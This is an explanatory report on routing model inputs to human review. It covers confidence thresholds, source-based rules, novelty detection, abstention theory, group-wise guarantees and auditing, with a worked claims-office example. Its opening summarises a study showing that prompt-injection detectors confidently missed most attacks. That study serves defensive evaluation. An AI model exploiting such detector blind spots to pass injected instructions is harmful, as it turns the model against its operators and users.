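Prompt injection is text in an input meant to make a language model follow the sender's instructions instead of its operator's. In October 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay tested whether confidence scores could be used to choose which texts needed a closer look (*From Detection to Decision*). They gave three detectors 47,611 test inputs, of which 41,981 were attacks. Each detector estimated the chance that an input was an attack. It allowed or blocked the inputs it classified with high confidence and sent the rest to another language model, GPT-5.5, for review.

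The detectors were often wrong with high confidence. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, for example, missed 93% of the attacks at its default setting and gave those an average attack probability of 1%. Temperature scaling raised that average to 29%, but the detector still missed the same attacks.

To miss only 1% of attacks, the system had to escalate 91.9% to 92.6% of all inputs, depending on the detector. Even then, it blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs. Lan and colleagues describe these figures as properties of this test set, not as recommended thresholds, and warn that real traffic wouldn't consist mostly of attacks.

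The high false-alarm rate comes mainly from the reviewer, which the team had set to avoid misses almost regardless of how many false alarms it raised. In an earlier calibration test, it caught every attack but also flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs. A more discerning reviewer could clear many of those inputs, but it would still have to read nearly all of the attacks, because the detectors' scores didn't separate attacks from harmless inputs well enough to block them automatically.

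The 92% figure also depends on the mix of inputs. If the reviewer flagged nearly everything it received, as the calibration test suggests, the detectors sent it only about 41% to 46% of the harmless inputs. In ordinary traffic with few attacks and similar harmless inputs, the detectors would probably escalate a share closer to that range. An office with enough reviewers to check a tenth of its post would still need several times as many.

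## Inputs of a kind never seen before

So far the claims office has received only forms, scans and photos, even when their mix or error rates changed. An unseen category is a kind of input that was absent when the office built its policy. Metadata doesn't always reveal it. If the office takes over another insurer's customers and some of them send faxes, the source field contains a name that no rule mentions. But the field still contains "scan" if a customer scans a type of hospital bill that the model has never processed.

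*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that learned from lung scans made before 2019 and may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19. The new scans could come from the same hospital and machine as the old ones, so a rule based on either would treat them as familiar. Conversely, a branch that changes its name looks like a new source, although its documents are the same as before.

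### Accepting or reviewing an unknown source

The rule "send every phone photo to a clerk" accepts everything else by default. The office could instead list the sources it accepts without review, here online forms and scans, and send clerks the rest. The two rules treat known sources identically, but the first accepts input from a new source without review, while the second sends it to a clerk. The camera rules for eye-screening software take the second form.

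Suppose 500 faxes now arrive each week in addition to the usual 10,000 documents. The model misreads 200 of the faxes, which brings its weekly errors to 790. It gives low confidence to 150 of the faxes, including 90 of those it misreads.

| Policy | Documents reviewed | Fax errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo rule, accepting unknown sources | 1,000 | 0 | 250 |
| Photo rule, reviewing unknown sources | 1,500 | 200 | 450 |
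| Old confidence threshold | 1,150 | 90 | 390 |

The threshold needs no default, because the model scores every fax. Extra reviews under the threshold also find more errors, 60 per 100 reviews compared with 40 per 100 when clerks read every fax. But the threshold accepts 350 faxes with 110 errors, a rate of 31%, compared with 3.2% for accepted documents before the faxes came. Those errors cost £22,000 a week at £200 each, while reviewing the 350 faxes would cost £4,200, including the cost of the clerks' own mistakes.

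The review default catches the most errors because it sends the most documents to clerks. If clerks could read only 1,000 documents, they might read all the faxes and a random half of the photos, which would catch 325 errors. A random 1,000 of the 1,150 low-confidence documents would contain about 339 errors. An office that adopts the review default therefore needs spare staff, or a plan for what clerks should stop reading when a new source arrives.

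The office has to choose a default before it knows what kind of documents will arrive. Accepting a source as bad as the faxes costs £34,000 a week more than reviewing it. Reviewing 500 documents a week from a source as good as the online forms wastes £4,000 a week. If those were the only two possibilities, reviewing by default would be cheaper whenever the chance of a bad source was above about 11%. A mistaken decision to review is also easier to correct, because clerks who read the new documents soon notice that the model gets them right, whereas nobody sees the errors in a source that the office accepts.

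A learned router that uses the source field needs a default too. Its training data contain no faxes, so the score it gives a fax depends partly on how the software encodes an unknown source name.

### Releasing a new source from review

Without a way to release new sources, the office would keep them all in review forever by default. Suppose the office wants to be 95% sure that a source's error rate is below 4%, the rate at which the clerks themselves err. If the true rate were 4%, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen documents would be 0.96ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 74. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the target rate, gives 75.

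So about 75 audited documents without an error are enough. Given the office's costs, review is no longer worth the money once the error rate falls below 6%, and 49 documents without an error would be enough to show that it has. As before, two clerks should read each document.

This test rarely releases a bad source, but it also holds back most good ones. A source with a 2% error rate, like the online forms, has a 22% chance of producing 74 documents without an error. A test with a larger sample can allow some errors and be just as strict with bad sources. If the office audits 425 documents and releases the source when it finds ten errors or fewer, a source with a 2% rate passes about three times in four. The office receives more than 425 faxes a week, and clerks already read them all, so the extra cost is about £1,700 for the second readings.

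The office should fix the sample size in advance. If it waited for a run of 74 documents without an error, even a bad source would pass eventually. The sample should also cover the whole source, since the first 75 documents might all come from one branch on one day. The test can't detect changes in the source after it passes.

### Why a model can be confident about something new

A classifier divides its confidence among the categories it was trained on, so a model that sorts claims into theft, fire and water damage must assign a dog bite claim to one of the three. It could spread its confidence evenly among them, but ordinary training doesn't make it do so.

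Suppose a simple two-way classifier's log-odds are twice an input's distance from the boundary between the two answers. At a distance of 1, the classifier assigns its answer a probability of 88%. At a distance of 5, the probability is 99.995%, even if no training example was more than 2 from the boundary. This probability keeps rising as inputs move further beyond the training examples.

*Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019) describes a classifier that used two sensor readings to predict whether a wall-following robot was turning sharply right. The classifier was almost 100% accurate on its training examples, which covered a small part of the possible readings, but 66% accurate on test examples from a wider range. Its confidence was very high in regions with no training examples.

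One remedy resembles a provenance rule, but it depends on an input's content rather than its source. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into boxes, each with upper and lower limits on the sensor readings, and the system rejects inputs from boxes with too few training examples. People can read the limits and see where to collect more data. The boxes suit a few sensor readings better than the millions of pixels in a photo.

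### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have built many detectors to flag unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the model's answers. Some use the model's output, for example by flagging inputs for which even the most likely class has a low probability. Others use the model's features, the numbers it computes from an input just before producing an answer, and flag inputs whose features are far from those of the training data.

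Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both kinds of detector measure the wrong thing. A low probability shows that the model's output doesn't clearly favour one known answer, which is common with familiar but ambiguous inputs. A model that distinguishes cats from dogs may still give one of them a high probability when shown an aeroplane. They tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. On average, detectors based on the output also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures.

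Detection based on a network's features fails for a related reason. The team trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network's training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

Li and colleagues also found problems with the usual remedies:

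- Adding an "anything else" answer works only if its training examples resemble what arrives later. A network that learned "anything else" from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters or mice.
- Training the model to be unsure about a varied set of outside pictures made it better at detecting most new classes. It also cut accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on altered pictures of familiar classes.
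- Measures of disagreement between plausible models, such as the members of an ensemble, get worse at detecting new inputs as the amount of familiar training data grows, because the models come to agree.

Larger models detect unfamiliar pictures better, but the improvement with size is slow. Even with features from the largest model tested, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures could not fully separate them, and detectors trained only on familiar pictures did worse.

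This is strong evidence against using such scores to recognise novelty, but a deferral policy only needs to find the inputs that the model gets wrong, and a model can be right about an unfamiliar input. One test in the study counted it as a failure when a language model was confident about sentence pairs from a new collection, even though that collection uses the same three labels as the training data.

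Heng and Soh's distance score compares an input with past right and wrong answers, to detect errors rather than novelty. They tested it on Amazon reviews that differed from the training data, using a scale where lower is better. Plain distance from the training examples scored 0.750, their distance score 0.422, and the top-class probability alone 0.401. Combining the last two gave 0.387, a small gain. The claims office couldn't include faxes in such a score until it had checked some of them.

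### Documents that fit no category

The closest evidence to the claims office's problem comes from software that sorts scanned pages into 16 types, such as invoices, letters and forms. Most researchers train and test it on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (2022) added a test set of 1,002 pages of the same 16 types from new sources, and another of 2,915 pages of other types, such as court filings and sheet music.

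*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) tested newer models on both sets. Seven models that use only the page image were 89% to 93% accurate on the original test pages and 61% to 71% accurate on known types from new sources. Three models that use the text lost only 2 to 6 percentage points.

The models' confidence did little to distinguish unseen types from known ones. For nine models, the average top-class probability on pages of unseen types ranged from 0.82 to 0.93, although every possible answer was wrong. Larson and Leach then set thresholds that accepted 95% of the pages of known types from new sources. The best of 13 models still accepted 59.5% of the pages of unseen types. If an office received 1,000 pages of known types and 100 of unseen types, such a threshold would send clerks 50 of the known pages and about 40 of the unseen ones, and would accept the other 60 or so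 unseen pages with a wrong label.

The researchers had also found label errors in about a tenth of the collection. Retraining on corrected labels made it easier to separate known from unseen types in eight of nine models. All nine became more confident on the unseen types, but where separation improved, confidence on the known types rose by more.

A provenance rule would have had a different weakness here, because both test sets came from the same two sources, general web searches and a public archive of government and legal documents. An office that had handled only tobacco papers would treat both sources as new and, by default, send all 3,917 pages to a clerk, including every page of an unseen type. Once the office had released the two sources from review, the source field would not help it tell a court filing from an invoice.

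### Why a learner has to abstain

No learning method can be accurate on every possible set of new inputs if it must answer them all. Suppose a program has to learn which claims qualify for automatic payment, and a claim qualifies if its amount is between two unknown limits. All past claims were for £100 to £1,000, and all of them qualified. Upper limits of £1,000 and £10,000 fit those claims equally well but give different answers for a claim of £5,000. Either answer is wrong under one of the two limits, and if every new claim is for £5,000, the program is then wrong every time. More past claims from the same range wouldn't show which limit is correct.

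Abstention isn't enough if the program has to decide in advance which inputs to accept. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that someone who finds one input that the program accepts and gets wrong can send it again and again. The program can prevent this only if it looks at the new inputs, without their answers, before choosing which to accept. Looking at a batch also helps reveal novelty that is hard to see in a single input. For example, one invoice from an unknown roofing firm looks ordinary, but 300 in a day stand out.

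Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a procedure called Rejectron, which assumes that the true answers follow one fixed function from a known class, such as all rules with a lower and an upper limit.

1. Find a function h in the class that fits all the labelled training inputs.
2. Look for another function in the class that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs still accepted, meaning more than a share ε of the whole batch.
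3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2 until no such function remains.

In the payment example, h might have an upper limit of £1,000. A function with a limit of £10,000 fits the same past claims, so the procedure rejects the £5,000 claims if there are enough of them. Few errors remain when the procedure stops, because the true function also fits the training data. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, step 2 could have picked the true function, and the procedure would not have stopped. The procedure also rejects few ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training input and new inputs of the old kind resemble those.

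The size of the guarantee depends on the number of inputs, n, and the VC dimension of the class, d. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. For rules with two limits, d is 2. With n labelled inputs and a batch of n new ones, the theorem holds with probability 1 − δ for

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

With 10,000 of each and δ at 5%, ε is 7.6%. Accepted errors make up at most 7.6% of the batch, and the procedure rejects at most 7.6% of a normal batch. This holds even if someone who knows h and all the training data replaces any of the inputs. The procedure has no fixed limit on how many of the altered inputs it rejects, and it shouldn't, since all of them might be unfamiliar.

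A second version of the theorem covers future inputs from the same new distribution, but its limits are looser. With the same numbers, accepted errors could reach 26% and needless rejections 13%. Both theorems are much less useful for neural networks, whose VC dimension can be in the millions. With a VC dimension that large and 10,000 documents, the limits would exceed 100%.

A related procedure that uses no labels did better than these limits suggest in an experiment with handwritten letters. The training set had only lower-case letters, while the test set also included capitals. The procedure rejected mostly capitals, and accuracy on the accepted letters was high.

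### Paying for each abstention

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives each abstention a fixed penalty α and each error a penalty of 1, as in Chow's rule. For every function that fits the training data, the method calculates the total penalty if that function were the true one. It then chooses the abstentions that make the largest of these totals as small as possible. The calculation uses only the labelled training inputs and the unlabelled new ones, all of which are known.

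They prove that the average cost per input is at most

αD + (2d/n) log₂ 3n,

where D is the distance between the old and new distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a twentieth of the new documents are of an unseen kind and the rest are as before, so that D is 0.05. At the claims office, α is 0.06. With d at 2 and n at 10,000, the limit is 0.003 + 0.006 = 0.009, or the equivalent of nine errors per 1,000 documents. The first term is what it would cost to review exactly the unseen kind, as if the office had known which documents those were.

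The second term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the limits in the 2020 theorems shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate if it limits errors on new inputs and rejections of old ones separately. Kalai and Kanade avoid this restriction by measuring a single loss on the new inputs. The tradeoff is that their result for a shifted distribution holds only on average.

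### What efficient methods assume

Both methods repeatedly call a routine that finds the best-fitting function in the class. For many simple classes, no known routine does this in a reasonable time. A coarser approach accepts or rejects the new data as a whole. Early algorithms of this kind were fast, but they could reject an entire test set because of a tiny shift in the data.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) relaxes both limitations. Its algorithms find and remove regions where nearly all the points are outliers, so they lose few ordinary inputs. For classes such as halfspaces, which split the inputs with a flat boundary, this gives the first reasonably fast way to reject single inputs, as well as whole-batch tests that tolerate a shift about as large as the permitted error rate. The new inputs can be anything, but the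 training inputs must follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction.

Some such assumption seems unavoidable. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) showed that any method for rejecting single inputs can be turned into one for rejecting whole batches. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove the converse, so rejecting batches is no easier. A fast method for either task that made no assumptions about the training data would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even if it worked only for halfspaces. They get round this for halfspaces by letting the learner choose inputs and ask for their labels before the new data arrive.

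### What a live queue breaks

These theorems apply to a batch of inputs, and a claims office that handles each document on arrival doesn't have one. It could run Rejectron on last week's post and apply the result to this week's, since one version of the theorems covers future inputs from the same distribution. But last week's post contained no faxes, so the theorems wouldn't cover the first faxes to arrive.

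*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that arrive one at a time. Ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an opponent can insert any number of others. The learner is penalized for each wrong answer and for each abstention on an ordinary input, but not for abstaining on an inserted one. It receives the true answer after every input.

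Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give much sharper limits for the same problem. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then over 10,000 inputs with d = 2 it makes at most 64 mistakes and, on average, abstains needlessly at most twice. If it doesn't know the distribution, and the opponent fixes the inserted inputs in advance, the numbers of mistakes and needless abstentions can each grow no faster than √(dT), where T is the number of inputs. Quadrupling the number of inputs would then double the limit on mistakes and halve the limit per input. They prove that no learner can do better in general.

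The table lists the assumptions behind each result and the ones that fail at the claims office.

| Result | Main assumptions | What the live queue breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One fixed true function from a known class; unlabelled new inputs available in advance | The first documents of a new kind arrive with no batch to compare them with |
| Kalai and Kanade | The same, and a fixed cost per abstention | The same, and the cost of a review rises once clerks have no time left |
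| Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan | A convenient distribution of training inputs; unlabelled new inputs in advance | No advance sample; real documents are unlikely to follow such a distribution |
| Goel, Hanneke and colleagues | One fixed true function; true answers after every input; free abstention on inserted inputs | The office doesn't learn the answers for accepted documents, and every review costs money |
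| Blanchard and colleagues | The same, but some versions hide the answer after an abstention | The same |

In the last row's versions with hidden answers, the learner sees the truth when it answers and not when it abstains. The claims office sees the truth only when its model abstains. The learner in those versions improves by observing its own mistakes, which the office doesn't see.

The assumption of one fixed true function can fail in any office. Two identical smudges may stand for a 1 on one form and a 7 on another, so no function of the image is always right. Goldwasser and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the best function in the class errs on a share η of inputs. No method can then guarantee that errors and rejections total less than a constant times √η, and √η is 10% when η is 1%.

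An office that can wait could collect the day's post and process it overnight. This would give the 2020 and 2021 methods the batch they rely on, since they don't need answers for the new documents, but it would delay each customer by up to a day.

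## Using both, and checking what was accepted

The photo rule fails when photos arrive with false labels, and the confidence threshold fails when the model makes confident mistakes. Each can catch some of the errors the other misses. At the claims office, ranking documents by both source and confidence catches slightly more errors than either policy alone. An office can combine the two in several ways, which differ in how many labelled documents they need and how they fail.

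### Rules first, then confidence

The simplest design runs one policy after the other:

1. Send every document that matches a provenance rule to a clerk, whatever its score. One of the rules can cover unknown sources.
2. Score the remaining documents.
3. Send clerks the lowest-scoring of these until the review budget runs out.

This method needs only a table of errors by source and a confidence score, and people can still read the rules. It suits rules that allow no exceptions, such as a legal restriction to named cameras. Its weakness is that inputs selected by the rules take up the review budget first.

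| Reviews a week | Errors caught, rules first | Errors caught, ranking six groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 317 |
| 1,300 | 314 | 360 |
| 1,700 | 400 | 400 |

With 1,000 reviews, clerks read only the photos, and the score has no effect. With 1,300, they read every photo and a random 300 of the 700 low-confidence scans and forms. The other 400, many of them scans, go unread. The design matches the ranking only once clerks can read every photo and every low-confidence document.

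The rule also changes which documents are checked against the threshold. If the rule sends all photos to clerks, the error rate among the documents that pass the threshold is 2.3%. If the office later drops the rule, that rate rises to 3.2%, even with the same threshold.

### A threshold for each source

The office could instead take a labelled sample from each source, sort it by score, and use it to choose a separate threshold for that source. When a document arrives, the software applies its source's threshold.

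A single threshold can hide a large difference in error rates between sources. At the claims office's threshold, the error rate is 3.2% overall but 14% on accepted photos. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a shared threshold can keep the largest group within its error limit while a smaller group exceeds it.

Suppose the office wants an error rate below 6% on the accepted documents from every source. It can accept all the forms (2% wrong) and the high-confidence scans (5.3%), but no photos. Clerks then review 1,300 documents and catch 360 errors. That is 300 reviews over budget, so the office has to allow a higher error rate for photos or hire more clerks.

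Confidence scores can also mean different things for different kinds of answer. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) studies a small language model that fills in product details, or leaves a field empty if no value applies. The model's confidence score is the average log-probability of its output. Doubtful answers go to a larger model instead of a person.

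The score was less useful when the model left a field empty. About 47% of the fields it wrongly left empty scored in the same top range as 75% of its correct decisions. The model's error rates were similar for yes-or-no values (19%) and text values (22%), but a threshold of −0.05 would have sent 14.5% of the yes-or-no values and 48.3% of the text values to reviewers. This is probably because text can be worded in many ways, which lowers the probability of any one wording.

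The team tried separate thresholds for five types of detail and accepted every decision to leave a field empty. This sent 19.3% of cases to the larger model, compared with 26.4% under one shared threshold for values. The share of filled-in values that were correct hardly changed (81.5% with separate thresholds, 81.7% with the shared one). But the team didn't report results for a shared threshold that sent 19.3% of cases, which might have achieved some of the same reduction with similar accuracy. With separate thresholds, 80.9% of filled-in values were still correct when only 10.9% of cases went to the larger model.

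### Guarantees within each group

Group-conditional conformal prediction gives each group its own guarantee. As before, conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) defines the group version as

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α,

which means that for inputs X in group G, the set C(X) contains the right answer Y at least 1 − α of the time. If the groups don't overlap, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction achieves this as follows:

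1. For each of the n labelled documents in a group, calculate how badly the right answer fits, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
2. Sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the group's cutoff.
3. For a new document from that group, include every answer whose misfit is no higher than the cutoff.

The office can then accept documents whose set contains exactly one answer. With α at 5%, each group needs at least 19 labelled documents, because otherwise the position in step 2 is past the end of the list. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a group with no labelled data the most cautious setting. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a related method that sends a whole group to the fallback if no threshold passes.

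Nineteen labels are enough only because the guarantee is weak. It applies to all the documents in a group taken together, not to the accepted ones separately. Suppose the sets miss the right answer for 50 of 1,000 photos, and 400 photos are accepted because their sets contain a single answer. All 50 misses could be among those 400, which would make the error rate for accepted photos 12.5%.

A guarantee about accepted documents requires far more labels. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels each group needs for an 80% chance of passing a test of whether its error rate is below 10%. They use Geifman and El-Yaniv's test, with the guarantee's permitted 5% chance of failure divided among the groups.

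| Groups | True error rate on accepted inputs | Accepted inputs to label in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

As groups are added, the number of labels needed for each group rises slowly, although the total still grows quickly. A true error rate close to the limit raises the number much more. If the claims office tested one source at a time against its 6% limit, labelling 150 forms would give the forms an 82% chance of passing. The high-confidence scans would need about 6,700 labels for an 80% chance, which is nearly four weeks' supply of those scans.

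An office short of labels can merge groups. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, merging groups by their true error rates raised the share of inputs that could be accepted with a guarantee by 15.7 percentage points, compared with merging to even out the amount of data. Using estimated error rates raised it by only 0.5 points. Holding back some labels to compare candidate mergers increased the gain to 6.0 points, but trying random groupings also achieved much of that gain.

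*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that one cutoff works nearly as well as separate cutoffs if the misfit numbers are distributed similarly in every group. If groups overlap, as photos and Hungarian documents do, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a method whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per group, so halving the error takes four times as many labels.

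### One router that uses metadata

A third design trains one router on the source, the confidence score and anything else on file, and the office sets one threshold on its output. Training needs checked answers from every source, including for documents the old policy accepted. Like any learned router, it can pick up chance patterns in the sample or rely on falsified labels.

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tested whether group information works better inside the score or in separate thresholds. Claude Sonnet 5 filled in 13,859 fields from the text of 800 receipts, and 49% were right. The aim was to accept as many fields as possible with an error rate of at most 10%. The study grouped fields into three levels by how clearly each value could be traced to a place on the receipt.

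| Score | Fields accepted, one threshold | Fields accepted, a threshold per group |
|---|---|---|
| Simple combination of five signals | 13.4% | 21.8% |
| Learned score with more features | 31.8% | 30.7%, with errors over the limit at 10.3% |

Separate thresholds helped the simple score a lot but made no difference to the learned one, which already used the same information. Field type, which is closer to metadata, gave a similar result. A learned score that included field type accepted 32.6% of fields. When Gurram removed field type from the score and used it to set separate thresholds instead, the share accepted fell to 25.0%.

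An office that can train its own score should therefore include the source in it. Separate thresholds make more sense when a supplier provides a fixed score, but even then the gain is uncertain. When two other language models read the same receipts, grouping by traceability gave no significant advantage. On a smaller collection of forms, under a stricter guarantee, a single threshold accepted 28.0% of fields, while separate thresholds accepted 14.9%.

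Errors also clustered by document, so the labels provided only about half as much information as the same number of independent labels would have. The claims office would have the same problem if many of its labelled scans came from one faulty machine.

### Switching policies for unfamiliar inputs

The fourth design uses one policy for familiar inputs and another for unfamiliar ones. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes an early version, in which a detector sends unfamiliar inputs to a person and a learned router assigns the rest. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is adjustable because the model may still do better than people on inputs that differ only slightly from its training data.

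Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system facing changing data should switch policies as uncertainty rises. An earlier thesis with the same title, by Pearson (2024), describes the design and reports results for bank-account fraud:

1. Estimate how common applications like a given one were among past fraudulent applications, and separately among legitimate ones.
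2. Use a later month's data to set a minimum for each class.
3. If a new application falls below both minimums, send it to an expert, preferring those with the best average record who still have time.
4. Otherwise, let a learned router choose between the model and the experts.

The system adjusts the minimums to fit the experts' workload. It needs past answers from each expert as well as a detector that recognises unfamiliar cases.

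The test used synthetic applications based on real ones. An alert model had flagged about 29,000 of them as suspicious, and 12% of those were fraudulent. Pearson simulated the experts and added random noise to a fifth of the test cases. Five experts handled 40% of cases, and each had labelled a fifth of the training data. The table shows the average penalty per 100 cases, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as 0.056.

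| Noise | Router alone | Unfamiliar cases to experts, the rest to the model | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.06 |
| Categories only | 5.07 | 5.23 | 4.81 |
| Low, all fields | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.18 |
| Medium, all fields | 5.84 | 5.71 | 5.25 |
| High, all fields | 5.89 | 5.75 | 4.83 |

The switch cut the router's cost by 18% under high noise and made almost no difference when only numbers changed. A second method lowered the router's confidence gradually as cases became less familiar. It did as well as the switch under low noise (5.17) but worse under high noise (5.48), because it still left some unfamiliar cases to the model.

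Random noise is easy to detect because it produces combinations that real applicants rarely have. A new type of fraud that looked like an ordinary application would go to the router as usual. The detectors tested on images and documents often missed new kinds of input, and a switch that depends on such a detector would miss them too.

Another possible trigger is the router's own uncertainty. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* lets a router return a set of options. If the set contains both "model" and "human", the router can't reliably predict which would do better.

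### Why accepted inputs need checking

None of these designs reveals errors among the documents it accepts, so clerks who see only deferred documents could miss another fault like the one in the scanning software. A better policy makes such errors harder to notice, because people come to trust the documents it accepts.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate without a limit on how fast that rate can change. The method audits automated payments at random and calculates an upper limit on their error rate. It then adds an allowance for the age of the audits and automates only the score ranges where the total stays below a target.

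In one example, 6,643 audited payments averaging 15 days old contained 85 errors. With no allowance for the payments' age, the upper limit on the error rate was 1.9%, just under the 2% target, so the system approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. People decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. In all, 1.5% of the approved payments were fraudulent.

More auditing doesn't always mean more work. In Deng's simulations on these payments, with results arriving three days late, total human review was lowest at a 10% audit rate:

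| Payments audited | Total human review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With fewer audits, the system had too little evidence to automate as much, and with more, the audits took up the time that automation had saved. The age of the evidence also limited automation. Allowing for the error rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points a day cut the share of payments automated from 84.4% to 5.4%.

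Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use audits to move the threshold itself. People review everything below the threshold and spot-check each other case with probability γ. The aim is to let a chosen share α of all errors escape review. Each time a reviewer finds an error, the threshold moves by

η(1 − π − α)/π,

where π is the probability that the case would be reviewed and η controls the step size. Suppose α is 40% and γ is 1%. An error found below the threshold has π = 1 and lowers the threshold by 0.4η. One found in a spot check has π = 0.01 and raises it by 59η, because it stands for about 100 errors above the threshold.

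The share of errors that escape differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected total number of errors. With η at 0.001 and 590 errors a week, the claims office would be within 3.6 percentage points of its target after a year, however the documents changed. But the method assumes that reviewers never miss an error, and it doesn't keep the number of reviews within a fixed limit. A single error found in a spot check would raise the threshold by 0.059, which could send clerks far more documents than they have time to read.

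### What 100 audits a week would cost

Suppose the claims office reserves 100 of its 1,000 weekly reviews for a random sample of the documents its policy accepts. This leaves 900 reviews for the documents the policy sends to reviewers.

| Policy | Errors caught by 1,000 ordinary reviews | Errors caught by 900 | Errors found by the audit | Weekly cost of the lost catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo rule | 250 | 225 | 4.0 | £4,200 |
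| Confidence threshold | 300 | 270 | 3.5 | £5,300 |
| Ranking six groups | 317.1 | 302.9 | 3.2 | £2,200 |

The ranking loses least because it drops reviews of high-confidence photos, which are its least useful reviews. The other two policies drop reviews at random. With the confidence threshold, the office could reduce the loss by instead dropping reviews of the highest-scoring documents in the low-confidence pile.

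Clerks make mistakes too, so a second clerk should reread the audited documents where the first clerk disagrees with the model, which is about seven documents a week.

One week's audit gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Three errors in 100 documents have a Wilson interval of 1% to 8.5%. After 13 weeks, 41 errors in 1,300 documents would narrow the interval to between 2.3% and 4.3%, provided nothing had changed in the meantime.

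The office can improve the audit by dividing it equally among the three sources. Under the ranking, this would find about seven errors a week instead of three, because more of the audited documents would be photos. The weekly cost would fall to about £1,400. An equal split would also expose the faulty scanning software much sooner, since 33 high-confidence scans would contain nine or ten errors instead of about two. The fault adds 400 errors a week, at a cost of £80,000. If the office can restore the old software, finding the fault one week earlier would pay for a year of audits.

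### Auditing the rules themselves

Auditing a sample means comparing the model's answers with a record of the correct ones. If the model learned from past human decisions, someone also has to check whether those decisions are worth copying.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, studied this problem in the US allocation of kidneys from deceased donors. Organ procurement organisations normally offer a kidney to patients in order of priority. They sometimes depart from this order to place a kidney before it deteriorates, which is unfair to the patients they skip. The team trained models to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers.

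Two of the models produced readable rules based on facts such as the donor's age and test results. Each rule had a 99% Wilson interval for the chance of early acceptance, and could recommend an action only if the whole interval lay above or below two-thirds, the point at which the better action changed. These rules decided 93.5% of 21,574 test cases. The other 6.5% were meant for human review, but the study used XGBoost, a more complex model, to decide them.

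The team then had an AI agent based on GPT-6 audit 113 rules against medical literature. No clinicians checked its verdicts. The agent kept 62 rules, changed 43 to defer to a physician, and proposed the opposite action for eight. With these changes, the rules would still settle 81.0% of test cases. Of the cases that only one model's rules had settled, 32% went back to review, compared with 10% of those on which both models agreed.

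The audit shows that a reviewer can check 113 rules instead of thousands of individual cases, but it is weak evidence that the verdicts were right. The agent chose its own 20 sources and criteria, and it judged many rules in batches. The researchers had also told it to prioritize rules that moved kidneys out of order because of high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, and six of the eight proposed reversals concerned such rules.

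### The case against combining

Adding the source to the claims office's confidence threshold catches 17 more errors a week, worth about £3,400. If maintaining the combined policy costs more than that, the office should keep the threshold alone. Adding confidence to the photo rule catches 67 more errors a week, worth about £13,400. An office with only a provenance rule therefore has a stronger reason to combine the two than one that already has a good confidence score.

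Every added part needs upkeep. If the supplier changes how the scores work, an office with a threshold for each source has to reset three thresholds instead of one. Each threshold needs new labels, and a random sample contains few photos. Problems are also harder to trace. If clerks suddenly receive fewer photos, the cause could be false labels, higher scores or a change in what customers send.

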